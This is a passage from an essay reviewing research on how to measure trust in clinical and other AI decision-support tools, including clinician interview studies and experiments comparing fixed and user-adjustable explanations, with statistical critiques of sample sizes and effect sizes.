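Researchers can then calculate how often each person follows right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. The trusting nurse described earlier followed every recommendation, so she scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. Her sceptical colleague scores 87.5% and 75%.

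When the error rate is realistic, the share of wrong advice each nurse rejects is a crude measure. If the program is right 80% of the time and each nurse sees 20 patients, she gets only four pieces of wrong advice, so her rejection rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Researchers can add more errors, but participants may then grow more suspicious than they would be in a clinic.

Agreement also doesn't show that the advice had any influence, because the nurse might have made the same decision without it. Researchers can deal with this by asking for a decision before the advice appears and again afterwards. When the answer is a number, they can calculate the weight of advice:

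weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (program's estimate − first estimate)

If the nurse first puts the patient's risk at 20%, sees the program's estimate of 34% and settles on 27%, she has moved 7 of the 14 points toward the program's figure, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the program, and 1 means that she adopted its figure. The drawback is that nurses in a real clinic may not make an estimate before they look at the screen, and making one first could lead them to rely on the program less than usual.

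Logs of clicks and time can show whether a nurse opened the settings, what she changed and whether she changed it back, but not why. A long time on the settings page could mean that she was interested or that she was lost. A nurse who never opens the page may be happy with the defaults or may not have noticed it. Logs are most useful when combined with a few questions about what the person was trying to do.

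### Checking that people noticed the control

A manipulation check tests whether an experiment changed what the researchers meant to change. Scharowski and colleagues intended the self-driving car to seem riskier than the chatbot, so they asked participants to rate the risk from 0 to 100. The car averaged 64 and the chatbot 27. The badly behaved systems averaged 67 and the well-behaved ones 24, so participants noticed both differences.

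An experiment on control needs to measure both whether people knew what they could change and whether they felt they had any influence. Without both measures, the results for trust are hard to interpret.

| Felt control in the group with controls | Trust in that group | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Feeling in control may build trust, though the controls may have helped in other ways |
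| Higher | No different | Feeling in control probably adds little to trust, if the study was large enough |
| No different | Higher | Something else raised trust, such as better information |
| No different | No different | The controls may have gone unnoticed, so the idea is still untested |

Scharowski and colleagues generally advise against measuring anything with a single question, but they used one for risk because it served only as a check. The control item in the System Causability Scale could also serve as a check, and it is probably more useful that way than as part of a total score. It would suit a study in which only some participants can change the level of detail, but a study of generation control would need a different question.

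The order of questions about control and trust also matters. Asking about control first draws attention to the settings and may influence the trust ratings. If researchers ask about trust first, a nurse who has just rated the program highly may also rate its controls generously. Asking about control in a pilot study with different people avoids both problems. McGrath and colleagues ran a pilot to confirm that readers noticed the intended differences between the described systems.

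People can feel in control of a slider that does nothing, so researchers who measure perceived control have to verify separately that moving the slider changes the output.

### How many people a study needs

Different questionnaires have different scales, so researchers often report differences between groups as an effect size called Cohen's d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

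The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their group's average. In a study by McGrath and colleagues, trust averaged 4.55 out of 7 for a self-driving car described as performing well and 2.95 for one described as performing badly. The standard deviation was about 1, so the averages differed by about 1.6 standard deviations, written as d = 1.6. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

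The smaller the effect, the more people a study needs to detect it. For two groups of equal size, a useful rule of thumb is

people per group ≈ 15.7 / d²

Dividing 15.7 by the square of the standardized effect size gives the number of people each group needs for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. The 15.7 is twice the square of 1.96 + 0.84, where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and 0.84 to 80% power. An effect of 0.5 requires about 63 people per group and an effect of 0.25 about 251, because halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

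In McGrath and colleagues' tests of the full questionnaire, effect sizes (d) ranged from about 1.5 to 2.5, but those tests compared good systems with bad ones. Adding a slider to an otherwise identical program will probably have a much smaller effect. Clinicians are also hard to recruit. A study with ten in each group would reach 80% power only for effects of about 1.25 or more, so it could miss a smaller but worthwhile effect.

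A control's effect on trust is harder to detect when many people don't use it. Suppose a setting raises trust by 0.5 standard deviations among people who use it, but only 30% do, as with the slider in Hsu and colleagues' feed experiment. If it does nothing for the others, the average for the whole group rises by only 0.15 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 698 people per group instead of 63. Comparing only the people who used the setting with the group that had none would make the effect look larger, but would have the same self-selection problem as that experiment.

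Imprecise questionnaires cause a similar problem, because random error in the answers increases the standard deviation, which makes d smaller. If half of the variation in a trust score is random error, a study needs twice as many people as it would with a perfect measure, so a true effect of 0.5 would require about 126 people per group. This is a reason to use several good items instead of a single question.

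Researchers need fewer participants if everyone tries both versions of the program, because each person serves as their own comparison. The total needed is about 15.7 × (1 − r) / d², where r is the correlation between a person's scores on the two versions and d is the effect size. If both are 0.5, the study needs about 32 people, compared with 126 in two separate groups. But a nurse who has just used the adjustable version may be annoyed to find the settings gone and rate the static version lower than she otherwise would. Varying the order lets researchers check for this effect but doesn't prevent it.

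## What users say they want to adjust: interviews, surveys and usability studies

Designers have to decide which controls to build before anyone can test whether those controls raise trust. They usually decide by showing people a prototype and asking what they think. Most of these studies have between 7 and 24 participants, which is too few to show how common a wish is, but they give a much more detailed picture of what people want than a questionnaire can. Participants often want a better display rather than the extra settings the designer expected.

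### Users outside medicine

In their bird study, Panigrahi and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation. A heatmap coloured the regions of the photograph that most influenced the program's output. A concept explanation listed features such as "wings", with a bar showing the importance of each. A prototype explanation matched parts of the bird to parts of the training images. Each kind came in a static version and three interactive versions, which used the importance slider, the editing menus or overlays. With the heatmap overlay, for example, participants could hover over a bright patch to see the name of that part of the bird.

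Eighteen of the 24 participants liked the overlays, and the group ranked them significantly above both the static and the editable versions. Half the participants praised the slider, but Panigrahi and colleagues report no significant preference for it over the static display. Eight people used the slider to cut information away and seven used it to add information gradually, so no single starting position would have suited both groups.

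The overlays' popularity is weak evidence that people want control, because the overlays supplied labels that the static version lacked. Someone who couldn't tell which part of the bird was highlighted might have been just as happy with printed labels. Panigrahi and colleagues acknowledge that their interactive and static versions were not directly comparable.

Of the 24 participants, 20 found editing the photograph useful for understanding how the model reasons, but half found it overwhelming, so at least eight thought both. Some also wanted to try other birds. Eleven struggled to work out which edit had caused which change. Most of the difficulty seems to have come from too many things changing at once, and having only about two minutes with each explanation probably added to it. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest allowing one edit at a time, offering fewer options, and making the default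 view good enough for people who never touch the controls.

Speckmann and colleagues built IXAII, a prototype that lets people choose among four explanation methods and several formats. They interviewed three experts and four lay users, who spent one to two hours exploring its explanations of a program that classifies iris flowers from four measurements. The response was very positive. One lay user with no prior knowledge was able to answer most of the exercise questions, and another said the guide and plain names made the prototype easy to navigate. Two experts wanted more ways for developers to explore the data, such as detailed histograms.

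Speckmann and colleagues call the choice of formats a key finding, but they quote no comments about switching formats. The participants also had no simpler version to compare IXAII with. The charts were small because each flower had only four measurements. A patient's record may have dozens of inputs, and four methods of explaining them could be a burden.

### Details on request

Progressive disclosure is a long-standing principle of interface design in which the user sees a simple view first and can ask for the details. One example is the nurse's one-line summary, which expands into a full list of contributions. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) turned to this principle for AI explanations after a more obvious design disappointed them.

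Springer and Whittaker built the E-meter, a program that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is by adding up weights for individual words. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text. The other also coloured each word, as the person typed, to show how it affected the rating. Before trying either, 74 people watched animations of both and expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate, rating it 4.57 on average against 4.24. Each person then used both versions to write about a recent emotional experience. Asked which one they would use again, they split evenly, 37 to 37, and their trust in the two versions didn't differ.

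Thirteen people said the colours were distracting, and one of them would have minded them less if they could be turned off. However, scores on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ between the versions. Other participants noticed mistakes. One participant's most negative thought rested on the word "isolated", which the program had marked as unimportant, and the participant couldn't overlook the mistake.

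Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the plain gauge thought it took the whole context of their writing into account. It didn't, because both versions used the same word weights. Some users therefore preferred less detail because of a false belief that the detail would have corrected.

In a second study, six students saw the colours while typing and six saw them only after finishing, by clicking a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Several students wanted the program to highlight only the strongly emotional words. Some were puzzled that "I" counted as slightly negative, although research links frequent use of it to low mood. Four thought the colours contradicted the gauge because they expected the rating to be a simple ratio of green words to red ones. One of these students worked out after some thought that "upset" lowered the rating more than other words.

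Springer and Whittaker concluded that a system should start with simplified feedback and let users build a more accurate picture when they want one. This makes sense for people who are overwhelmed, but the researchers don't report whether the students preferred the button. Simplified feedback also appeals to people partly because it hides errors, and hidden errors matter far more in a clinical tool than in a mood gauge.

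*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) compares short and detailed explanations of an AI system's training data, shown either all at once or in stages. Participants who received the detailed explanation in stages processed more content than the others, and reported about as much mental effort as people who saw only a summary. People preferred the summaries because they found them comfortable, but they didn't evaluate the AI system any better as a result.

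### A ventilator screen with two levels

*An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface whose contents were determined by clinicians' preferences. The interface is for a planned program that will recommend ventilator settings in intensive care, such as how much air to deliver with each breath. In an earlier questionnaire, the team showed future users rough sketches of 17 explanation concepts and used their choices to narrow these to five.

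Users wanted two of the five selected items next to the recommendation: the program's certainty and a warning when an input value looks highly unusual. They wanted the other three available elsewhere: a list of the inputs the program had received, the importance of each input, and simplified rules approximating how the program reached its recommendation. Counterfactual explanations were among the original 17 items but were not selected.

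Jung and colleagues turned this selection into a mock-up with two levels. The main screen shows the recommendation with its certainty and any warning, and a button opens a second screen with tabs for the other three explanations. Four physicians and four nurses from a German university hospital then assessed the mock-up. The two professions met separately so the physicians wouldn't influence the nurses. Each group discussed the explanations and chose its favourite among versions with different amounts of detail. Each person then rated the chosen version.

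Both groups liked the first level, but they disagreed about the second. For the list of inputs, the physicians chose the fullest version, which gave every value and the time it was measured. They wanted this list in a separate section instead of on the second level. The nurses chose the shortest version, which showed only whether each input was available. "Not too much information! Keep it simple," one of them wrote. Both groups preferred a chart of the seven most important inputs to a chart of all of them. The nurses doubted that nursing staff would use even the short chart in daily work, and one physician wondered what consequences to draw from it. By the end, the nurses wanted only the first level for themselves, with the second available to anyone more interested.

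The nurses wanted more detail than the physicians about the warning on the main screen. They wanted to see the exact value that had triggered it, which the physicians thought unimportant. The nurses also asked for a way to mark a warning as seen and to correct a wrong value by hand. All of this would help someone at the bedside deal with a faulty reading, so the nurses may have wanted details they could act on, rather than less detail overall. Jung and colleagues similarly suggest that nurses make rapid adjustments during frequent checks, while physicians often fit the program's output into a broader diagnosis.

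Correcting a value is also a stronger form of control than opening a second screen, because it would change the recommendation, which changing the presentation never does. Relatedly, the physicians thought that they, not the program, should judge whether a measurement was out of date.

All four physicians considered the simplified rules unsuitable for clinical practice, although three agreed that the rules were easy to understand and well presented (the fourth gave no answer). They feared a "false" sense of security, in which a less experienced colleague might learn rules from the screen that nobody had clinically validated. Because the physicians objected so strongly, Jung and colleagues didn't show the rules to the nurses, whose opinion is unknown.

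The difference between the physicians and nurses may have little to do with their professions. The physicians came from a research group involved in the project and had taken part in earlier stages of the design, while the nurses were seeing the design for the first time. The nurses' session also included a longer introduction and a slightly revised mock-up. Jung and colleagues accept that familiarity with AI and experience of ventilation could account for some of the difference, but they cite other research that also found nurses wanted concise information they could act on.

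A two-level screen can serve both groups without anyone having to agree on how much detail to show. The risk is that nurses will miss important information because they never open the second level, and Jung and colleagues warn designers not to put anything necessary only there.

### Advice that clinicians can ignore

Perfusionists run the machine that takes over from the heart and lungs during cardiac surgery. Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, worked with eight of them in three stages: interviews, feedback on sketches, and tests of a tablet prototype. The perfusionists liked the idea of AI as a "second pair of eyes", but didn't want to have to respond to it, because they might not have time during an operation. One predicted "a lot of resistance" to anything compulsory.

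Most of the users' requests concerned the advice rather than how the program explained it. They wanted to hide or dismiss suggestions and to set their own alert thresholds, since practice varies between hospitals. They were also interested in giving feedback that the system could learn from, a form of model control. Seelam and colleagues caution that such learning would need careful technical and clinical validation.

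The perfusionists saw explanations in three forms (a decision tree, a table of probabilities and a counterfactual) and preferred the tree. One said it helped them make their own decision. The ventilator physicians, however, rejected simplified rules in both text and tree form, objecting that the rules would only roughly approximate a complex model. This difference probably arose because the surgery study had no AI model. Experts on the team wrote its recommendations and explanations by hand, so a tree could show all the reasoning behind them. Perfusionists might like trees less if the trees had to describe a real AI model.

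In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses working in intensive care in Australia about a program that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Seven of the 14 wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. Ten wanted timely information they could act on, such as trends in vital signs, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased.

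Rahman and colleagues recommend letting clinicians adjust the level of detail to suit their expertise. This recommendation goes somewhat beyond the interview findings. An on/off switch is enough to make an explanation optional, and a good short explanation might satisfy most of the people who asked for one.

Two participants said that the need for explanations depends on experience, and Rahman and colleagues conclude that junior staff benefit more from them. That may be right, but the remarks they quote on this point come from senior staff, and only three of the 14 participants had less than ten years' experience. People's guesses about their colleagues are weaker evidence than what they say they want for themselves. This also applies to the ventilator study, where both groups doubted that their colleagues would use the explanations.

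Tools like IXAII let users switch between explanation methods, which can give different reasons for the same prediction. Rahman and colleagues also showed clinicians pairs of explanations that named different factors or ranked the same factor differently. Most weren't troubled as long as the alert was right, although three said that ambiguous factors could cause confusion. However, every alert in the exercise was right. When an alert might be false, there is a real risk that clinicians who can switch methods could settle on whichever explanation supports what they already think, since 12 of the 14 said that agreement with their own reasoning affected their trust.

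In a study of asthma care in England, clinicians were free to ignore a computer program's advice but didn't always feel free to. Morton, Santillo and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting the implementation of clinical decision support systems in primary care*, interviewed 23 clinicians about the program, which recommends treatment changes based partly on a breath test for inflamed airways. It follows rules written by specialists and doesn't use machine learning. Sixteen clinicians looked at the program or its training materials with invented patients, and seven nurses used it in real appointments.

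Some clinicians who tried the program with invented patients felt that it was giving them orders. The nurses who used it with real patients treated its recommendations as suggestions, and several overrode them. They were already free to do so, but one said she wasn't sure how to disagree, and some wanted to record their reasons. In response, Morton and colleagues added a text box for those reasons, with a note that the clinician and patient could decide against the recommendation. These additions barely changed what clinicians could do, but were meant to make them feel freer to override the recommendations.

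Other requests were more practical, such as adding notes to a printed plan for the patient. Clinicians also wanted to see how the program had reached its advice, because the first version gave only the recommended action. One nurse dismissed a recommendation as basic and assumed the program had ignored the breath test, though the program had used it. Another clinician overrode advice to increase a patient's medication because the patient felt well, and decided the test must be wrong. Morton and colleagues then added the reasoning to each recommendation, explaining, for example, that a patient with few symptoms can still have inflamed airways.

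The ventilator nurses had good reason to ask for less on the screen, but an explanation that omits the main reason for the advice may lead people to reject the advice on mistaken grounds. Morton and colleagues also worry that emphasising the freedom to override could make the program less effective where it is most useful, such as when the evidence supports reducing a patient's medication but the clinician would prefer not to change it.

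One GP in the study expected nurses to follow the program more closely than doctors would. No doctors used it with real patients, so the study can't test this.

### A survey that combines control with transparency

Testing whether people who feel more in control are also more willing to use AI takes a larger sample than interviews provide. In *The Digital Transformation of Healthcare Through Intelligent Technologies*, Marinescu, Oncioiu and Ghibanu (2025) surveyed 440 healthcare professionals in Romania about AI-based clinical decision support. They analysed the answers with a structural equation model, which estimates several connected regressions together.

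People who scored higher on "perceived control and transparency" had more favourable attitudes to these tools. A score one standard deviation higher went with an attitude about 0.42 standard deviations more favourable (coefficient 0.423), after allowing for the other factors in that part of the model. The coefficient for intention to adopt the tools was 0.447.

The score combines responses to three statements. The first, "I retain the ability to modify AI-generated recommendations based on clinical judgment," is about control. The second is that the tools explain their recommendations transparently. The third is that they *must* be fully transparent, which is an opinion about what AI should be like, so someone who finds current tools completely opaque could agree with it.

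Two people can get the same result for opposite reasons, as with a combined score for trust and distrust. A doctor who can change any recommendation but never sees an explanation might answer 5, 1 and 5, while a colleague who gets excellent explanations but can't change anything might answer 1, 5 and 5.

The coefficient has the same problem. To keep the algebra simple, suppose the survey had one score for control and one for transparency, with equal spread and a correlation of r, and added them together. If only transparency affected attitudes, with a true coefficient of b, the combined score would have a coefficient of

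b × √((1 + r) / 2)

Marinescu and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88 for their three items, which implies an average correlation of about 0.7 between them. At that correlation, the combined coefficient would be 0.42 whether the true effect was 0.46 for transparency and zero for control, zero for transparency and 0.46 for control, or 0.23 for each. A hospital therefore can't use this result to decide whether to pay for better explanations or an override button.

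Separate scores would help, but with a correlation of 0.7 even a survey of this size would estimate the two effects imprecisely. An experiment that changes one factor and holds the other constant would be better.

The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Marinescu and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.462 from attitude to perceived control as well, and a one-time survey can't show which comes first.

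Two of the paper's tables also conflict. One shows negative correlations between the combined score and both attitude and intention, while the other shows positive relationships. The first table also links higher perceived costs to a greater intention to adopt, which contradicts the rest of the paper, so that table probably contains an error. Even if the positive coefficients are right, the survey's only statement about control is about changing recommendations, not adjusting explanations.

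### Requests by user group

The table collects the main requests and preferences from the interviews and prototype tests.

| Request | User group | What they wanted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | Some E-meter users | Fewer coloured words, or an off switch | Springer and Whittaker |
| Detail | Ventilator physicians | All input values, with times, in a separate section of the interface | Jung and colleagues |
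| Detail | Ventilator nurses | Certainty and warnings, with the rest on request | Jung and colleagues |
| Detail | Intensive care doctors and nurses | Short, optional explanations | Rahman and colleagues |
| Format | Perfusionists | Decision trees with colour coding | Seelam and colleagues |
| Format | Intensive care doctors and nurses | Clear graphics with little text | Rahman and colleagues |
| Timing | Perfusionists | Explanations both during and after surgery | Seelam and colleagues |
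| Timing | Intensive care doctors and nurses | Information early enough to act on | Rahman and colleagues |
| Features shown | Ventilator physicians and nurses | The seven most important inputs | Jung and colleagues |
| Features shown | Intensive care doctors and nurses | Trends and the patient's history | Rahman and colleagues |
| What-if inputs | Some bird-study participants | More birds to edit | Panigrahi and colleagues |
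| Correction | Ventilator nurses | A way to fix wrong input values | Jung and colleagues |
| Correction | Perfusionists | Feedback that the system could learn from | Seelam and colleagues |
| Override | Perfusionists | A way to hide or dismiss suggestions | Seelam and colleagues |
| Override | Asthma clinicians | Freedom to disagree and record why | Morton and colleagues |

A designer could meet many of these requests, such as showing seven inputs, adding trends or replacing text with a graphic, by improving the fixed display instead of adding settings. Correction and override do require controls, because no default can anticipate which value will be wrong or which patient will be an exception. Clinicians in several of these studies wanted to make the final decision, and far fewer asked to change how the program computes an explanation.

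What-if inputs appealed mainly to people exploring a model out of curiosity. The ventilator clinicians had no interest in adding counterfactuals, and the perfusionists preferred decision trees. Jung and colleagues mention another study in which clinicians viewed counterfactuals positively, so the reaction may depend on the task. A diabetes nurse discussing lifestyle changes has more use for "what if her BMI were 28?" than someone adjusting a ventilator has for a similar question.

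### Why a request doesn't predict use

Small samples provide little evidence of how common a preference is. If only 47% of nurses preferred a shorter display, four nurses chosen at random and asked separately would still all prefer it about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The ventilator nurses weren't a random sample, and they chose their version together after a discussion, so their agreement is weaker evidence still. Counts from open interviews can also miss preferences. Six of Rahman and colleagues' participants raised certainty or bias, but the other eight may not have thought of either.

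Participants also choose from the options researchers show them. The ventilator users picked from 17 sketches, and the perfusionists compared three explanation formats. Someone who has never seen a tool that lets them hold a feature fixed in a counterfactual search is unlikely to ask for one.

Mock-ups also leave out much of what makes a control useful or annoying. The ventilator mock-up had no patient cases. The perfusionists tested theirs outside the operating theatre, and the experimenter told them some of the patient information. Clinicians in these tests don't have to decide whether opening an explanation is worth the time it takes from a patient. Jung and colleagues note that what intensive care clinicians say about an explanation may not match how they use it, so records of real use matter.

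People can struggle with the controls they asked for, even in a calm test. The perfusionists had wanted to filter a live feed of events in the operating theatre and to revisit explanations after surgery, so Seelam and colleagues built both features. Five perfusionists then completed 84% of the test tasks without help. They had the most trouble filtering the feed and switching between the surgery and review modes.

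## Experiments comparing fixed and adjustable explanations

Interviews and usability tests show which controls people ask for, but not whether having them changes what people understand, trust or decide. To test that, researchers randomly give some people a static explanation and others an interactive one, then compare the groups. Few studies seem to make this comparison. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, covers 85 articles that describe the explanations they tested, 44 with interactive interfaces and 42 with static ones. These counts total 86, so if the survey classified every article, only one tested both.

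### Early results

An influential early comparison found that interactive explanations helped people understand a program but took longer to use. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked 199 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to learn how a program sorted applicants to graduate school. The program used 15 attributes, such as test scores and grades, to place each applicant in one of four categories from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

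Two groups had an interactive explanation that let them change an applicant's attributes and watch the decision change. Two other groups could only browse a fixed set of applicants. In each pair, one group also saw a bar chart of how the attributes added up to the decision. A fifth group saw only a list of the attributes.

All participants answered 12 questions about the program, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more. Three questions used attributes with hidden names so that participants couldn't answer from general knowledge of admissions. Cheng and colleagues report that people with interactive explanations answered about two more questions correctly, rated their own understanding about half a point higher on a seven-point scale, and took 4.75 minutes longer.

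These figures are slightly too large because the baseline in that analysis appears to include the group that saw only a list. Comparing each interactive group with its static counterpart gives a gain of about 1.8 questions without the bar chart and 1.5 with it. The interactive groups took a little over four minutes longer.

Trust differed little between the interactive and static versions. Without the bar chart, the interactive version scored about 0.2 points higher than the static one on a seven-point scale, and with the chart it scored about 0.2 points lower. Each group had about 40 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Participants' comments suggest another reason for the result. Some objected to a machine making admissions decisions at all, and understanding the program better would not remove that objection. One of them thought the program was reliable but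 still felt uneasy about it.

Later studies found that people liked interactive explanations but did no better with them. In *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*, Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022) tested four versions of an explanation on 80 people in an insurance scenario. According to Kölmel and colleagues, participants were more satisfied with the interactive design but did not understand the program any better. The interactive part was only a sorted ranking and display of the relevant features.

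*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) reports a much larger test, with 1,296 people on each of three tasks. Participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or which of five professions a short biography described. The static explanation gave the program's prediction and coloured the inputs that mattered most. With the interactive one, people could also change the defendant's details, or delete words from the biography, and see the new prediction.

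People with interactive explanations made no better decisions than the others and agreed with the program's mistakes just as often. With 216 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting even a fairly small effect. But in both defendant tasks, more people with interactive explanations said the program's help was useful. Participants in the interactive conditions took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others.

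The interactive explanations may have directed people's attention to the wrong inputs. In the task about release before trial, people who had used them were more likely to name age and type of offence as important to their decisions, and less likely to name prior convictions, one of the three inputs most strongly related to the outcome. In the reoffending task they named race and sex more often, although only race was among the three most predictive inputs in that data. Liu and colleagues worry that interactive explanations reinforce existing biases. The layout might also contribute, because an input with its own slider or menu can look important even when it has little effect.

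### When control brings extra information

In the experiments by Cheng and Liu, people with the interactive explanation could also learn more about the program, so it is hard to tell whether any benefit came from the control or the extra information.

One question in Cheng and colleagues' quiz shows the problem. It asked whether raising an applicant's verbal score from 150 to 165 would help more than raising the quantitative score by the same amount. People with the interactive version could have tried both changes while exploring, but those with the static version had to work out the answer from applicants who differed in many ways at once. Liu and colleagues' interactive group likewise saw numerical weights and extra predictions that the static group didn't.

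Extra information can help users even without new settings. Kölmel and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bove and colleagues in which people exploring a loan decision understood it better and were more satisfied when they saw several counterfactuals instead of one.

The difference matters to anyone deciding what to build. Suppose a nurse uses a slider to see what the diabetes program would predict for her patient at three different BMIs. If a colleague understands the program equally well after reading the same three predictions in a printed table, the clinic doesn't need the slider.

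The extra information should normally favour the interactive group, so it casts more doubt on the gain in understanding that Cheng and colleagues found than on Liu and colleagues' failure to find better decisions.

### An experiment designed to separate control from information

Kölmel and colleagues designed their 2026 experiment to remove this flaw. They gave 64 students on technical courses 30 minutes to work out how a program classified some invented data. Each case had five features, labelled A to E, and an outcome, F. Features A, B and C affected the outcome, while D and E were related to each other but did not affect it. Because the letters had no meaning, students couldn't rely on what they already knew about loans or illness.

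Students could choose among ten cases and click a button to get ten counterfactuals for the chosen case, as often as they liked. A slider for each feature set how readily the search would change it, and the slider's lowest position excluded the feature altogether. The three groups differed in who controlled the sliders:

- In the fixed group, every slider stayed at its neutral setting.
- In the system-randomized group, the program picked new settings at every click, with a 15% chance of excluding each feature. Students could see the sliders but not move them.
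- In the user-controlled group, students set the sliders themselves.

Kölmel and colleagues expected the system-randomized group to do best, because it would see varied counterfactuals without having to operate the sliders. It didn't.

| Average score | Fixed | System-randomized | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Satisfaction with the explanations (1 to 7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
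| Self-reported understanding (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Seconds spent on each case | 65 | 114 | 52 |

The groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or on the test of understanding. The user-controlled group was significantly more frustrated than both other groups and rated their own understanding significantly lower than the fixed group rated theirs.

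Control did change what students did. Those with working sliders averaged 124 selections and requests for counterfactuals, about twice the fixed group's 63. But they also excluded features at 33% of their opportunities, more than double the rate in the system-randomized group. Kölmel and colleagues think the students did this to simplify the task. The system-randomized group spent the longest on each case, perhaps because students were looking for a reason behind the random settings.

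The students with the most control thought they understood the least, although their test scores were similar. Kölmel and colleagues see this as consistent with the illusion of explanatory depth, because the fixed group would have overestimated what it knew. The wording of the question may also explain the result. It asked whether students understood how the application's algorithm worked, and the user-controlled group's application included five sliders, so that group had more to understand. Either way, the result is evidence against the worry that moving sliders makes people overconfident.

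Some of the frustration may also be specific to these sliders, which the paper describes in two incompatible ways. In one passage, raising a slider makes a feature less likely to change, but the lowest position forbids change, so the effect would reverse at the bottom of the scale. In another passage, the highest position gives the feature a weight close to zero, which would make it more likely to change. If students found the sliders as confusing as these descriptions, a separate "do not change" box might have frustrated them less.

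### What 64 people can and cannot show

With about 21 students in each group, the sample-size rule gives

smallest reliably detectable d ≈ √(15.7 / 21) ≈ 0.86

The smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect was above the usual threshold for a large effect. Satisfaction differed by 0.28 points between the fixed and user-controlled groups, with a standard deviation of about 1.1, so d was only about 0.25. Reliably detecting an effect of that size would take roughly 12 times as many people.

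The satisfaction result doesn't rule out an effect of control, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 points lower with control to almost 1 point higher. For the test of understanding, the interval runs from about 1.2 points lower to 0.6 points higher, so a large gain is unlikely but a small one is possible. The difference in frustration is much more convincing, with a d of about 1.15 between the fixed and user-controlled groups.

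### How equal was the information?

The paper's abstract describes the information as equivalent for all three groups, but its introduction describes it as equivalent only for the two groups whose settings varied. The introduction is more accurate, because students in the fixed group could request as many counterfactuals as they liked but only at the neutral settings, so they never saw what happened when the search had to leave a feature unchanged.

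Even the two groups with varying settings didn't have the same opportunities. For example, a student with working sliders who suspected that D and E didn't matter could test this in seconds by excluding A, B and C and clicking the button. If the search then failed, changing D and E was not enough to change the outcome. In the system-randomized group, the program would exclude all three features on only about 0.3% of clicks (0.15³). Judging by that group's averages, a typical student clicked about 70 times, so only about one in five would have seen this combination at all.

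Both differences should have helped the user-controlled group, but it still scored no higher on the test, so they can't explain why control failed to help. Researchers could match the information more closely by replaying one student's settings for another, much as Langer paired her lottery tickets.

Because the features had no meaning, Kölmel and colleagues' students had no reason to prefer a change in B to a change in C, whereas the diabetes nurse had a practical reason to freeze age. The students also had no decision to make. The experiment therefore tested whether sliders help people learn about a model, but not whether people value an explanation more when they can fit it to their own circumstances. It also didn't measure trust or perceived control, so it can't show whether students with sliders felt more in control or whether that feeling affected their trust.

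### Fairness and willingness to adopt

In *From Explaining to Engaging*, Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2025) surveyed 562 people about an imagined AI system that makes child welfare decisions for a public authority. Some people read a static explanation, some could reorder the factors behind the decision, and some could ask questions and get answers. These differences had no significant effect on how fair people thought the system was or how willing they were to adopt it. The content of the explanation and people's existing attitudes to AI mattered more.

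If the groups were roughly equal in size, each had about 187 people, enough to detect an effect of about d = 0.3. The result is therefore better evidence against a moderate effect than Kölmel and colleagues' sample could provide.

This result may not conflict with the research on procedural justice, in which having a say made decisions seem fairer, because neither option appears to have let people influence the decision. Reordering a list of reasons is different from telling an official that one of them is wrong. People were also judging an imagined case, and a parent facing a real decision of this kind might care much more about being able to question it.

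### A very small study that found higher trust

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* found the opposite result for trust. Participants played a loan approval game with two AI systems, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 with no explanation, 3.51 with a basic explanation of which features mattered, 3.87 with a more detailed one that added context, and 4.22 with an interactive one.

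The study had 15 participants, and each saw only one kind of explanation, so there were three or four people per group. The paper describes this as enough to detect medium effects, but that requires about 63 people per group. With four per group, the smallest detectable d is about 2 according to the sample-size rule, which underestimates it for groups this small. The difference between the interactive and detailed explanations was about 0.6.

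The paper reports a significant difference in trust between the groups. But if each person counts once and the groups are roughly equal in size, its averages and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.1, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Counting everyone twice, once for each AI system, would make the result significant, and this may be what happened. Two ratings from the same person are not independent, so treating them as if they came from different people exaggerates the evidence.

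The study also didn't give each group the same amount of information. Trust rose by 0.53 points with a basic explanation, by another 0.36 with a more detailed one, and by another 0.35 with an interactive one. The first two explanations were not interactive, so the last increase could easily have the same cause as the earlier ones, which is that people received more information. It is also hard to know what the interactive group could do, because the methods section describes asking queries while the discussion section describes exploring counterfactuals.

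Even if the effect were real, it might not be desirable. The paper reports that people were more accepting of the less accurate system when they could interpret its reasoning or interact with it to challenge it, but a bank would not want its staff to become more comfortable with a program that is wrong a third of the time.

Kölmel and colleagues cite another favourable result, from a 2025 study by Suffian and colleagues. Counterfactuals that took users' feedback produced more trust, satisfaction and understanding than those that did not. Feedback can make an explanation fit the user better, so this finding may reflect better explanations as well as control.

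### Stated trust and willingness to delegate
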